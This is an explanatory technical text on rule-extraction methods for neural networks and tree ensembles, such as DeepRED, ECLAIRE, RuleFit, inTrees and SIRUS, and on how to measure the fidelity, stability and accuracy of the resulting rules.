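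DeepRED gets rules from input to output by replacing each condition about a hidden unit with the rules that describe it, which can multiply the number of rules very quickly. Suppose every rule has three conditions, and four rules describe each condition. Replacing the conditions in a single rule gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules with nine conditions each. Doing the same for one more layer gives 64 × 4⁹, or almost 17 million rules. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions after each layer, but Zilke and colleagues still had to abort 46% of their 141 runs for exceeding 10,000 megabytes of memory or 24 hours. Most of the aborted runs ran out of memory while merging rules. For a network with 784 inputs that recognised the handwritten digit 1, only four of 21 runs finished, and all four first removed inputs that the network could do without.

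DeepRED did best on a network that determines whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. Using 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, it extracted rules that matched the network perfectly. A single decision tree fitted to the network's predictions for the same 150 combinations did no better than chance. The network computes the answer in stages, and its early units combine only a few inputs each, so 150 combinations were enough to show how every stage works.

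However, Zilke and colleagues built this network by hand, and a trained one might not divide the problem so neatly. A method like TREPAN could also have queried the network for the other 106 predictions. The perfect rule base has 128 rules with eight conditions each, which is too long for a reader to easily see that the network checks for an odd number.

On data from two invented formulas, DeepRED's best rules were more faithful than the single tree's for the formula that compares inputs with one another, which trees represent badly. The single tree did better on the other formula, which suits trees.

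### ECLAIRE

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids the multiplication by translating all of a rule's conditions at once. Its method, ECLAIRE, first learns rules that predict the network's output from one hidden layer. Suppose one of these rules has three conditions about hidden units and predicts "not repay". ECLAIRE marks each applicant in the data according to whether all three conditions hold, then learns rules that predict this mark from income, missed payments and the other inputs. If four rules are enough to predict the mark, ECLAIRE produces those four for "not repay" instead of 64.

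It does this separately for each hidden layer, going directly from that layer to the inputs, and combines all the resulting rules into one set that decides by majority vote. With the tree-learning program C5.0, running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers and to the cube of the number of cases.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a 2016 laptop to compare ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED on six tasks. They also included a single decision tree fitted to the network's predictions without using its units. The first task is artificial and depends on only two of ten inputs. Two tasks use gene activity in breast cancer, two use data from particle physics, and the last is to recognise 26 letters. The table gives averages over five splits of the data.

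| Task | Method | Fidelity | Rules | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Single tree | 53.0% | 1 | 0.2 |
| | DeepRED | 88.1% | 9,150 | 391 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87 | 4 |
| Cancer, receptor type | Single tree | 93.0% | 22 | 21 |
| | DeepRED | 92.3% | 4,141 | 329 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.7% | 48 | 61 |
| Cancer, tissue type | Single tree | 89.3% | 13 | 17 |
| | DeepRED | 89.3% | 599 | 523 |
| | ECLAIRE | 89.4% | 30 | 54 |
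| Physics, MAGIC | Single tree | 85.4% | 58 | 3 |
| | DeepRED | 81.0% | 5,143 | 708 |
| | ECLAIRE | 87.4% | 396 | 58 |
| Physics, MiniBooNE | Single tree | 94.1% | 151 | 87 |
| | DeepRED | 86.4% | 263 | 3,983 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.6% | 1,485 | 2,931 |
| Letters | Single tree | 60.3% | 468 | 5 |
| | DeepRED | 4.1% | 16,203 | 2,849 |
| | ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 1,219 | 473 |

ECLAIRE was faster than DeepRED on every task and at least as faithful. It also produced far fewer rules on every task except MiniBooNE, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to prune DeepRED's trees heavily to make it finish. ECLAIRE's number of rules also varied less between the five divisions. On the artificial task, its standard deviation was 16, compared with about 16,000 for DeepRED. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the difference to substitution, since small changes in each tree multiply when DeepRED combines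 the trees.

ECLAIRE did less well against the single tree. Leaving the artificial task aside, its fidelity was between 0.1 and 2 points higher on four tasks and almost 5 points lower on letters. It also needed between two and ten times as many rules and took up to 100 times as long. These are the best results from a range of settings for each method, so ECLAIRE might do worse on a new network. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues let it learn rules directly from the inputs as well as the hidden layers, its fidelity on letters rose to 64.7%, with 1,842 rules.

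The artificial task shows when hidden layers can help. The correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is above 0.5. Neither input predicts the answer alone, so a tree that picks one condition at a time has no useful first test, and the single tree produced only a default rule. A trained network must combine the two inputs somewhere in its hidden layers, and ECLAIRE can use the result. ECLAIRE's rules rarely used the eight irrelevant inputs, but it needed 87 of them to describe a pattern that four rules with two conditions each would cover.

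### When hidden units have no short description

These methods assume that a few conditions can describe a hidden unit's behaviour. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) tests this by searching for the best trade-off between the complexity and the error of M-of-N rules for each hidden feature. In the internal layers of deep networks, the search often found no rules that were both simple and accurate enough, possibly because a network can spread a concept over many units, so that no single unit corresponds to anything a person would name.

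Another option is to simplify the units. DEXiRE converts hidden-layer activations into on-or-off values and then looks for logical formulas that connect them. *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, which presents the evolutionary variant DEXiRE-EVO, says DEXiRE produces concise rules with accuracy and fidelity comparable to those of ECLAIRE, which sometimes produces longer rule sets. Rounding activations brings back the risk from the MofN example, where three half-active units together switched on a unit that the rule predicted would be off.

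González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, retrain the network so that rules are easier to extract from it. This suits an organisation that is free to use the retrained network. An auditor would first have to show that the retrained network behaves like the one already in use.

Language models also make it hard to choose what a rule's conditions should refer to. Most current language models are transformers, networks that convert each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. A threshold on one of those numbers would mean nothing to a reader, so a readable condition has to refer to the tokens themselves, for example that the word "not" occurs earlier in the sentence. With 50,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, there are already 50 million conditions of the simplest kind, "this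 token is in this position", which makes a search like SUBSET infeasible.

Conditions could instead refer to learned features, patterns of activation inside the model that researchers label by looking at the texts that produce them. The rules would be shorter, but they would depend on the labels being accurate, much as MofN's rules depend on KBANN's units keeping their original meaning. If a feature labelled "city names" also responds to surnames, a rule that uses it will mislead the reader even if it matches the model perfectly. Rules can also match one component closely but explain little of the model's final prediction, because later layers combine that component's output with many others.

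## Turning a tree ensemble into a short rule base

Every path through a decision tree is already a rule, but a tree ensemble has too many paths to read. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) trained 500 trees, each up to six tests deep, to predict household income from the other answers in a US survey of 4,000 people. A tree of that depth has up to 64 leaves, so the ensemble amounts to up to 32,000 rules. A single tree with four leaves is easy to read, but it accounts for only 28% of the variation in income among new respondents, compared with 55% for the ensemble.

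The two common kinds of ensemble build and combine their trees differently. A random forest trains each tree separately on a random sample of the cases and averages the predictions. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. In both, every case reaches one leaf in each tree, so a prediction from 500 trees combines 500 rules. The task is therefore to choose a few rules from thousands and decide how to combine them.

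### Every node can supply a rule

Suppose one tree in a lending model first tests whether income is below 30,000. If it is, the tree then tests whether the applicant has missed at least two payments. The tree has three leaves, which give three rules. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, also use paths that stop partway. Every node except the root, where all cases start, then supplies a rule, so this tree has four:

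- Income is below 30,000.
- Income is at least 30,000.
- Income is below 30,000 and the applicant has missed at least two payments.
- Income is below 30,000 and the applicant has missed fewer than two payments.

In general, a tree with t leaves has t − 1 tests. Each test leads to two nodes, so the tree supplies 2(t − 1) rules. At this stage they consist only of conditions, and each becomes a column in a table, with a 1 for cases that satisfy the conditions and a 0 for the others. Three of the ten loan applicants look like this:

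| Applicant | Income below 30,000 | Income at least 30,000 | Below 30,000, two or more missed | Below 30,000, fewer than two missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the columns are redundant. "Income at least 30,000" is always one minus "income below 30,000", and the last column is the first minus the third. A large ensemble contains a lot of this redundancy, and many of its rules differ only slightly in their thresholds.

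### Weighting the rules

Friedman and Popescu's method, RuleFit, uses the columns as inputs to a linear model. It first grows the trees, fitting each to a random part of the data and adjusting slightly for what the earlier trees already predict. The number of leaves per tree varies randomly around an average that the user sets. Trees with two leaves supply only rules with one condition, so rules that combine several inputs require larger trees.

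RuleFit then makes a column for every node. In Friedman and Popescu's main experiment, 500 trees with six leaves each gave 5,000 columns. RuleFit also adds the original numerical inputs, because rules describe gradual relationships badly. If income rises steadily with years of education, rules can only approximate the slope with many steps, while a linear term needs a single number. Before adding these inputs, RuleFit limits their extreme values so that a few outliers don't distort the linear terms.

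The complete model is

F(x) = a₀ + Σₖ aₖrₖ(x) + Σⱼ bⱼlⱼ(xⱼ).

Here rₖ(x) is 1 if case x satisfies rule k and 0 otherwise, lⱼ(xⱼ) is the value of input j after limiting, and the a's and b's are coefficients. Suppose a lending model has no linear terms and a₀ is 0.1. "Income below 30,000" has a coefficient of 0.2, and the rule that also requires two missed payments has a coefficient of 0.5. Applicant 1 then gets a risk score of 0.1, applicant 4 gets 0.3 and applicant 6 gets 0.8. The 0.5 is the amount that missed payments add for people whose low income has already raised their score, rather than a prediction for any applicant, so a reader cannot interpret the rule without the others.

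The last step chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ(Σₖ |aₖ| + Σⱼ |bⱼ|).

L measures how far the prediction for case i is from its true outcome yᵢ. The second part, the lasso penalty, is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A coefficient moves away from zero only if this reduces the error faster than it raises the penalty. The penalty rises at the same rate however small the coefficient is, so a rule that helps only a little keeps a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out of the model. A penalty on squared coefficients would be negligible near zero and would leave thousands of rules with tiny coefficients. The lasso also removes much of the repetition, because once one rule is in the model, a near-copy has little error left to reduce. A higher λ leaves fewer rules, and RuleFit uses the value that predicts best on cases held back from the fitting.

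The penalty on larger coefficients puts rules that cover very few cases, or nearly all of them, at a disadvantage, because they need a larger coefficient to make the same overall difference to the predictions. Friedman and Popescu's importance score for a rule combines its coefficient and coverage in a similar way.

The lasso typically sets 80% to 90% of the coefficients to zero. On 100 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 cases, RuleFit was on average slightly more accurate than boosted trees. But about 500 of the 5,000 rules remained, which is too many for anyone to take in when they all add to one score.

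Smaller datasets give shorter rule bases. Wu, Huang and Chang (2021), in *Understanding the complexity of sepsis mortality prediction via rule discovery and analysis*, applied RuleFit to 2,021 intensive-care patients with sepsis and got 77 rules for predicting death in hospital. They also checked how well each rule separated patients by survival, in case the lasso had kept some uninformative ones. Their final model used 62 rules and had a 78% chance of giving a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A doctor would still have to add up every rule that applies to a patient to see where the risk estimate came from.

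*Node Harvest* (Meinshausen, 2010) makes the weights easier to interpret. The method starts with about 1,000 nodes from a random forest. Nearly all have conditions on at most two inputs, and each contains at least five training cases. Each node predicts the average outcome of its training cases. No weight may be negative, and for every training case, the weights of the nodes that contain it must add up to one. Within these limits, the method finds the weights that minimise the squared error against the true outcomes.

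The prediction for a case is then a weighted average of figures that a reader can check. Among the ten loan applicants, 40% did not repay. This share is 50% among those with an income below 30,000, and 60% among those who had also missed at least two payments. If these three nodes have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, applicant 6 has a predicted risk of 0.2 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.5 × 60% = 53%.

A single tree fits the same scheme, with a weight of one on each leaf, and so does a forest of m trees, with a weight of 1/m on each leaf. Node harvest allows any weight from zero to one. Most weights end up at zero, although the calculation doesn't directly penalise the number of nodes. The root always keeps a small weight, so a new case that fits no other selected node gets the overall average.

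### Shortening the rules and putting them in order

RuleFit and node harvest select rules from the trees without changing them. However, the tree-growing algorithm picks each test for all the cases at a node, so a path can include tests that make no difference to the cases at its end. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) removes these tests and arranges the remaining rules as a rule list.

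inTrees takes only the conditions from the ensemble. It discards the prediction at the end of each path, which may rest on a small part of the data, and replaces it with the most frequent outcome among all training cases that satisfy the conditions. It then tries leaving out each condition in turn and computes

decay = (E₋ᵢ − E₀) / max(E₀, s),

where E₀ is the rule's current error, E₋ᵢ is its error without condition i, and s is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the decay is below a threshold such as 0.05, inTrees drops the condition.

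Deng works through a rule with three conditions and an error of 10%. Removing the third condition would double the error to 20%, a decay of 1, so the condition stays. Removing the second would raise the error only to 10.4%, a decay of 0.04, so inTrees drops it and 10.4% becomes the new baseline. Removing the first would then raise the error to 30%, so that condition stays too. Testing the conditions in a different order could produce a different rule, and Deng does not search for the best order. The formula is also very strict with rules that make no errors in training, because their E₀ is zero and even one new error gives an enormous decay.

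Many of the shortened rules are still near-copies. inTrees makes a 0/1 column for each and applies a feature-selection method that accepts a new column only if it adds enough information to those already chosen. Long rules must add more than short ones. To build the list, inTrees first removes rules with very low coverage, for example below 1%, and then repeats these steps:

1. Find the rule with the lowest error on the remaining cases. Higher coverage breaks ties, then shorter length.
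2. Add it to the end of the list and remove the cases it covers.
3. Recompute the error of every other rule, and of the default rule, on the cases that are left.

The list is complete when the default rule has the lowest error or no cases remain.

Deng illustrates this with an invented game in which a team of ten, chosen from 20 players, wins if it includes exactly one of players 1 and 2. A forest trained on 100 such games contained 1,835 different sets of conditions. One rule predicted a loss if players 1, 2 and 19 were all absent. Dropping the irrelevant player 19 raised its coverage from 7% to 22% without adding errors. The final list is as short as it could be:

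- If player 2 plays and player 1 doesn't, predict a win.
- Otherwise, if player 1 plays and player 2 doesn't, predict a win.
- Otherwise, predict a loss.

The lists were significantly more accurate than a single decision tree on 13 of 20 public datasets and significantly less accurate on five. The largest gain was in predicting the result of tic-tac-toe positions, where the error fell from 9.4% to 0.2%. Deng gives no accuracy figures for the forests, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by shortening them into lists.

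### Keeping the rules that recur

A short rule list is less useful if a slightly different sample would have produced a different one. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in factories, where engineers rerun an analysis as new data arrive and lose confidence in it if the rules keep changing. Trees are particularly unstable, since removing 2% or 3% of the training data can change a tree's structure considerably.

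SIRUS keeps a rule if it recurs in many trees of a random forest. Hardly any rule would recur in an ordinary forest, because one tree might split income at 30,000 and another at 30,150. SIRUS therefore lets trees split a numerical input only at its deciles, the nine values that divide the cases into ten equal groups. Exactly the same path can then appear in different trees, but a threshold can't fall between two deciles, even if the outcome changes sharply there.

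SIRUS then calculates the share of trees that contain each path and keeps the paths whose share exceeds a threshold p₀. This favors short rules, since a long path recurs only if all its tests do. Estimating the shares precisely takes about ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest. SIRUS stops adding trees once a repeat run on the same data would select, on average, 95% of the same rules. Finally, it deletes any rule whose column it can compute from the columns of more frequent rules, which leaves at most three of the six rules in a tree with four leaves.

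Each remaining rule has two outputs, one for cases that satisfy its conditions and one for all others, and SIRUS averages these outputs with equal weights. It selected seven rules from data on 887 Titanic passengers, 39% of whom survived. One rule gives a survival rate of 95% for women in first or second class and 25% for everyone else. Another gives 19% for men and 74% for women.

Equal weighting makes the rule base simple but pulls predictions towards the middle. A woman in first class who paid a high fare and travelled with a child gets the highest output from all seven rules, and their average is only 66%. No passenger can score higher, even though one of the rules correctly gives a 95% survival rate for such women. The average can still rank passengers well, and Bénard and colleagues measured ranking, but it can be a poor estimate of a passenger's probability of survival.

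Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with other methods on 19 public datasets. They measured stability as twice the number of rules that two lists share, divided by the combined length of the lists, so two lists of ten rules with seven in common score 0.7. The ranking error is the chance of ranking a random negative case above a random positive one. The table shows averages over the 19 datasets.

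| Method | Rules | Stability | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | – | – | 0.09 |
| Single tree (CART) | 9 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| RuleFit | 23 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Node harvest | 30 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

SIRUS was slightly less accurate than RuleFit but more than twice as stable. Its use of deciles alone doesn't explain the added stability, because Bénard and colleagues also gave the other methods data rounded to deciles when they measured stability. All the stability figures are probably too high for entirely new data, because they compare rule lists from the rounds of a ten-fold cross-validation, and any two rounds share eight ninths of their training cases. Bénard and colleagues also prove that SIRUS selects the same rules every time if the samples are large enough, but not how large the samples must be.

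The method did well on data from a semiconductor production line, with 590 measurements for each of 1,567 items, of which 104 failed testing. With six rules, it had a ranking error of 0.30, almost the same as the forest's 0.29. Node harvest needed 36 rules to reach an error of 0.32, and a single tree, with an error of 0.48, was hardly better than guessing.

A rule can recur for reasons other than its predictive value. Trees tend to split on inputs with many categories because these offer more ways to divide the cases. Bénard and colleagues warn that SIRUS is likely to select irrelevant rules that use such inputs, and advise merging categories or dropping the inputs.

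### Choosing rules within a budget

With RuleFit and SIRUS, the user controls the length of the rule base indirectly, through λ or p₀. Liu and colleagues let the user set a budget K and search for the best rules that fit within it. For each node k, a yes-or-no variable zₖ records whether the method selects the rule that ends there, and wₖ is the rule's weight. The method minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₖ wₖμₖrₖ(xᵢ))² + (1/γ) Σₖ wₖ²,

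where μₖ is the average outcome at node k and γ controls a mild penalty on large weights. Only selected rules can have a weight, and their total cost must not exceed K. If every rule costs 1, K is the maximum number of rules. If a rule costs as much as it has conditions, the method favours short rules. A third option charges for the number of different inputs in a rule. On data about wind speeds, the three options led to similar accuracy.

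The method also can't select two nodes on the same path. It has to set how far down each path to stop, so it chooses the length of each rule together with the number of rules. Liu and colleagues say that earlier methods, including RuleFit, cannot do this. That seems too strong for RuleFit as Friedman and Popescu describe it, because its candidates include the nodes partway down each tree. But RuleFit doesn't limit rule length and can keep several nested versions of the same rule.

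In the survey example, the method reduced the 32,000 rules to ten, which accounted for 50% of the variation in income, compared with 55% for the whole ensemble. A user can also compute solutions for a range of budgets to see where extra rules stop helping, which was at about 16 rules on the wind data.

Finding the best selection used to be impractical because each node doubles the number of possible selections. Liu and colleagues designed an exact algorithm that found the best 20 rules in an ensemble with about 1,500 nodes in under two seconds. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had not found them after three hours. For larger ensembles, their approximate version handled more than 95,000 nodes in under 30 seconds. They report that their method consistently outperformed existing rule-extraction methods on real datasets.

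The exact algorithm is guaranteed to find the best selection of rules from one ensemble. But an ensemble trained on a new sample would have different trees and thresholds, and its best ten rules might be quite different.

### Attaching probabilities to rules

Some rules come with a probability, for example "not repay, 95%". A lender can use this probability to set a stricter or looser cutoff without extracting the rules again. The obvious estimate, the rule's precision on the training data, can be unreliable when the rule covers few people. If it covers only five and none of them repaid, the estimate is 100%, but five cases are too few to be certain that a sixth person won't repay.

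*RCProb* corrects such estimates during the search for rules. It builds on RuleCOSI+, which merges the rules of different trees two sets at a time, removes rules that add nothing, and drops conditions that are unnecessary according to a cautious error estimate. RCProb replaces the raw frequencies used throughout RuleCOSI+ with two other estimates.

For most of the search, RCProb calculates a rule's probability from its individual conditions. It works out once how common each condition is among people who repaid and among people who didn't, then multiplies the figures for a rule's conditions. This is fast and draws on far more than five cases, but it assumes the conditions are unrelated within each group.

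For the final rules, RCProb mixes this figure with a second one, which combines the rule's own count with the ensemble's probabilities. The second figure in effect adds imaginary cases to the real ones. If the ensemble predicts an 80% risk for people covered by the rule, five imaginary cases would include four who don't repay. Adding these to the five real cases, none of whom repaid, gives nine out of ten, or 90%, instead of 100%. The second figure has the most weight for rules with low coverage, and the first gains weight as coverage grows. This is slightly surprising, since a direct count is most reliable when there are many cases, while related conditions remain related however many cases there are.

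The evaluation used random forests and gradient boosting on 23 datasets, 18 of them with two classes. The main measure was log-loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The median reduction in log-loss relative to RuleCOSI+ was 71.9% for random forests and 62.5% for gradient boosting. The number of rules fell by 38.7% and 38.5%, respectively. Macro-F1, a measure of correct classification that gives each class equal weight, showed no detectable difference.

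Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Assigning a probability of 50% to what actually happened gives a loss of 0.69, assigning 1% gives 4.6, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Making the probabilities less extreme in a few rules that give near-certain predictions can therefore reduce log-loss greatly without changing any predicted class. The drop in the number of rules also only partly measures simplicity, because fewer rules may each have more conditions.

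Users of RuleCOSI+ could instead correct its probabilities afterwards, using cases set aside for the purpose. In a separate test on six datasets, RCProb did better than the corrected RuleCOSI+ on every measure of probability, without needing the extra cases. The same correction improved RCProb further.

### New predictors made from old parts

RuleFit, node harvest and Liu and colleagues' method choose their weights to fit the true outcomes yᵢ. inTrees gives each rule the most frequent true outcome, and SIRUS gives it the average outcome. All five use the ensemble as a source of promising conditions and build a new predictor from them, so none produces a surrogate, which would have to fit the ensemble's predictions. RCProb is a partial exception because the ensemble's probabilities influence those of its final rules.

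Such a rule base can mislead someone who reads it as a description of the model, as the ten loan applicants show. Suppose the model is an ensemble and one of its paths has the conditions "income below 30,000, at least two missed payments, at least five years in the job". These conditions cover applicants 8 and 10, who both repaid, so inTrees would give the rule the prediction "repay", with no errors. But the model turned applicant 10 down, having incorrectly predicted that they would not repay. An auditor who relied on the rule would wrongly conclude that the model accepts people like applicant 10.

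Node harvest depends even less on the ensemble. Meinshausen found that the results are similar whether the initial nodes come from a forest or from random splits that ignore the outcomes, although random splits require more nodes. If rules from random splits predict about as well, the selected rules reveal little about how any particular forest works. Bénard and colleagues say that they want a readable model of the data and are not trying to explain a black box.

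This is not a drawback for an organisation that wants to replace the ensemble, or for a researcher interested in sepsis or semiconductors. An auditor can adapt most of these methods by replacing the true outcomes with the ensemble's predictions before selecting and weighting the rules. Even then, the rules may match the forest's predictions while using different inputs. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) therefore gave separate scores for matching the forest's predictions and for using the same inputs when they compared 12 methods, including inTrees, SIRUS and node harvest.

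## How closely the rules describe the model

Papers on rule extraction usually report how well the rules match the model as a single fidelity figure. This figure depends on the test cases as well as the rules, and it doesn't show where the rules and the model disagree.

### Rare predictions and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a fraud model flags 20 of 1,000 payments. A rule base that never flags anything agrees with the model on the other 980, so its fidelity is 98%, but an auditor can't use it to learn why the model flags a payment. A second rule base flags 15 of the same 20 payments and 25 others. It is far more useful, but its fidelity is only 97% because it disagrees with the model on 30 payments.

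Balanced fidelity corrects for this by measuring agreement separately for each class the model predicts and averaging the results. The empty rule base agrees with the model on 0% of the payments the model flags and 100% of the rest, for a balanced fidelity of 50%. The second rule base agrees on 75% and 97.4%, which averages to 86%. This figure can still mislead, because the model flags only 15 of the 40 payments that the second rule base flags. The rules' precision against the model's predictions therefore matters too, since someone who reads these rules as a list of what triggers the model would be wrong more often than right.

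The mix of cases also affects fidelity. Suppose a rule base matches a lending model on 95% of applicants under 60 and 60% of older ones. If a tenth of the test cases are older applicants, overall fidelity is 91.5%. At a branch where half the applicants are older, it is 77.5% with the same rules and model.

Rules have a harder time matching the model on inputs unlike the training data. In one of NeuroRule's breast-cancer settings, the rules agreed with the network on 94.7% of the ordinary held-out cases, where the network made no mistakes, but on at most 83.4% of the extreme ones. Measuring fidelity on unfamiliar inputs requires only the model's predictions, so an auditor can use records from another hospital or a later year before anyone knows the outcomes. This figure is worth reporting separately, since an average over familiar and unfamiliar cases can hide the drop.

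### The same predictions from different inputs

Rules can match a model's predictions without using the same inputs. Suppose a model rejects applicants from certain postcodes, and nearly all applicants there, but few elsewhere, have low incomes. A rule about income would match almost all the model's predictions, and an auditor reading it would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use postcodes. Changing only the postcode on a copy of an application and running the model again would reveal the mistake.

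Mairhöfer and colleagues measure this second kind of agreement, which they call structural similarity, by comparing the inputs an explanation uses with those each tree in the forest uses. For example, if a tree uses inputs 1 to 4 out of ten and the rules use inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5, they differ on two of the ten, so the distance is 0.2. The score is the average distance over all trees. It ignores thresholds and directions, so a rule that rejects people with high incomes could score as well as one that rejects people with low incomes. In a simulation with only two inputs, ten methods had a distance of zero simply because they used both inputs.

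### Twelve methods on random forests

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods in 11 simulation settings, each repeated 100 times, and on 67 public datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation. Each forest had 500 trees. For regression, they measured agreement by the typical size of the difference between the explanation's predictions and the forest's. For classification, they used the share of cases where the two differed, which is one minus ordinary fidelity and has the same weakness with rare classes. They also recorded the number of splits, conditions or coefficients, accuracy on the true outcomes, and running time. In the simulations, they knew which inputs affected the outcome, so they could check which ones each method used.

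Four of the 12 methods were discussed earlier in connection with shortening tree ensembles: inTrees, SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit. SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit normally learn from the true outcomes, but here they learned from the forest's predictions. The other eight were a linear model, five kinds of tree fitted to the forest's predictions (OC-CART, CTree, MOB, GUIDE and SLIM), and two methods that produce a representative tree (MRT and ART). GUIDE and SLIM used a linear formula in each leaf. MRT picks the forest's most typical tree, and ART builds a new one to resemble the forest's trees. An ordinary decision tree, fitted to the outcomes without the forest, served as a reference. Only six of the 12 methods were tested on the classification tasks.

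| Task | Closest to the forest's predictions | Closest to its use of inputs | Smallest | Best on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, simulated | Node harvest | Node harvest | ART | SLIM |
| Regression, 28 datasets | SLIM | MRT | ART | SLIM |
| Classification, simulated | OC-CART, ordinary tree | MRT | ART | CTree, inTrees |
| Classification, 39 datasets | inTrees | MRT | ART, CTree | inTrees |

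The entries show the best overall rank, regardless of the size of the lead. SLIM had the closest predictions on 23 of the 28 real regression datasets, but the size measure doesn't count the formulas in its leaves. In the simulations, the linear model and GUIDE matched the forest best where the true effects were linear.

Agreement with a forest's predictions can reveal little about the forest, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Two of the classification results show this. The ordinary tree, which had no access to the forest, matched its predictions about as well as OC-CART did, and better than any other method on noisy images of digits. On the real datasets, inTrees matched the forest best, although it chooses its rules by the true outcomes.

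Predictive and structural similarity differed most clearly for MRT. In two regression simulations, its use of inputs was closest to the forest's, but its predictions agreed least. The structural similarity is unsurprising, because MRT selects the tree with the smallest average distance to the others, where distance depends on the inputs used in their splits. In Deng's team game, where only two of the 20 players matter, RuleFit instead matched the forest's predictions best but used quite different inputs. In the linear simulations, the linear model's predictions were also close to the forest's, but its structural similarity was low.

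Mairhöfer and colleagues consider it a flaw when a method uses inputs that have no effect on the outcome. In a simulation with eight relevant inputs and 92 irrelevant ones, node harvest typically used seven of the eight and none of the 92, while MRT used all 100. This result favours node harvest for learning about the subject. But MRT's tree comes from the forest, so the forest does split on irrelevant inputs, which an auditor would want to know.

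Several methods often failed to produce a result. Node harvest stopped with numerical errors on 15 of the 28 regression datasets and on most folds of another. ART and RuleFit each exceeded the 24-hour limit on every fold of two large datasets, and ART did so on seven of ten folds of a third. SLIM failed on some folds of four small datasets. In classification, RuleFit produced nothing for two datasets and failed on some folds of four more, often because a category was missing from the training cases. The averages therefore cover different sets of tasks for different methods. Mairhöfer and colleagues mostly used default settings, so tuning could change the rankings. CRAN, the main repository for the statistical language R, has removed the packages for inTrees, SIRUS and node harvest, but archived versions remain for anyone who wants to repeat the work.

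### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

The disagreement over irrelevant inputs is one form of a conflict between fidelity and accuracy that Zhou described in *Rule Extraction* (2004). Suppose a test set gains one more case, which the network gets wrong. If the rules repeat the mistake, their accuracy falls, and if they give the correct answer, their fidelity falls. One configuration of an algorithm he had helped develop gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, while another gave moderate fidelity and high accuracy.

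Zhou concluded that the 1995 quality criteria mix two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims for an accurate, readable predictor, so it shouldn't be judged on fidelity. This is the goal of an organisation that plans to replace its model. An auditor instead needs rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims to show how the network behaves and so shouldn't be judged on accuracy.

The rules' accuracy and their fidelity to the model conflict only in cases where the model is wrong. Suppose there are two classes, the model is right on 95% of cases, and the rules have a fidelity of 85%. The rules disagree with the model on 15% of cases, but the model is wrong on only 5% of all cases, so on at least 10% the model is right and the rules are wrong. Correcting the rules there would raise both accuracy and fidelity. Many published rule bases are still at this stage, so their developers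 don't yet have to choose between the two.

Zhou cites several studies whose rules were more accurate than the network, so where the two disagreed, the rules were right more often. This may be because simplification removes accidental patterns, as Towell and Shavlik suggested for their DNA rules. The method may also have used the true outcomes to choose its rules, or the test set may be so small that the rules came out ahead by chance.

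If the rules predict outcomes more accurately than the model, an organisation that wants a new predictor has a reason to use them, though it should first check whether rules learned directly from the outcomes do just as well. The higher accuracy also means that an auditor who relies on the rules will miss some of the model's mistakes.

### Whether the same rules come back

Even a rule base with high fidelity may be one of many that fit about equally well, and another run might have produced a different one. The usual measure of stability is the Dice–Sorensen index, which Bénard and colleagues used for SIRUS. It is twice the number of rules shared by the lists from two runs, divided by the combined length of the lists.

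Two rules count as shared only if they are identical. Bénard and colleagues prove that, with continuous inputs, methods that choose thresholds freely from the data have an index of zero on independent samples, because the same threshold has no chance of occurring twice. An index of zero can therefore mean that the rules' thresholds differ only in their last digits, which is why the comparison of SIRUS with other methods used rounded data.

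SIRUS, which averaged 0.73, was also more stable than competing methods that don't start from a tree ensemble. Bayesian Rule Lists and CBA, which build rules from combinations of conditions that are frequent in the data, averaged 0.66 and 0.57. RIPPER, which adds conditions one at a time, averaged 0.34. Bayesian Rule Lists were more stable than SIRUS on seven of the 18 datasets where they ran, but they ranked cases less accurately, with an average error of 0.19 compared with 0.13. Stability is of little use by itself, since a model that always predicts the overall average is perfectly stable.

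Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, attribute RuleFit's instability mainly to the lasso. Rules from the same trees overlap heavily, and the lasso may keep one of two similar rules on one sample and the other on the next. Their version of SIRUS for numerical outcomes instead weights the recurring rules with a penalty on squared weights, which tends to share weight between similar rules. This makes the list of rules more stable, but it can make a variable's importance harder to read. On Los Angeles ozone data, SIRUS kept two rules about the height of a temperature inversion, with thresholds of 2,110 and 2,960 and weights of 0.14 and 0.10, and neither weight shows how much inversion height matters overall.

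What to resample depends on the purpose. A researcher studying ozone should draw new data and repeat every step, including training the forest, because a real pattern should reappear. An auditor examining one fixed model should redraw only the cases used to query it, so that any change in the rules comes from the extraction method. The SIRUS figures apply to the researcher's situation.

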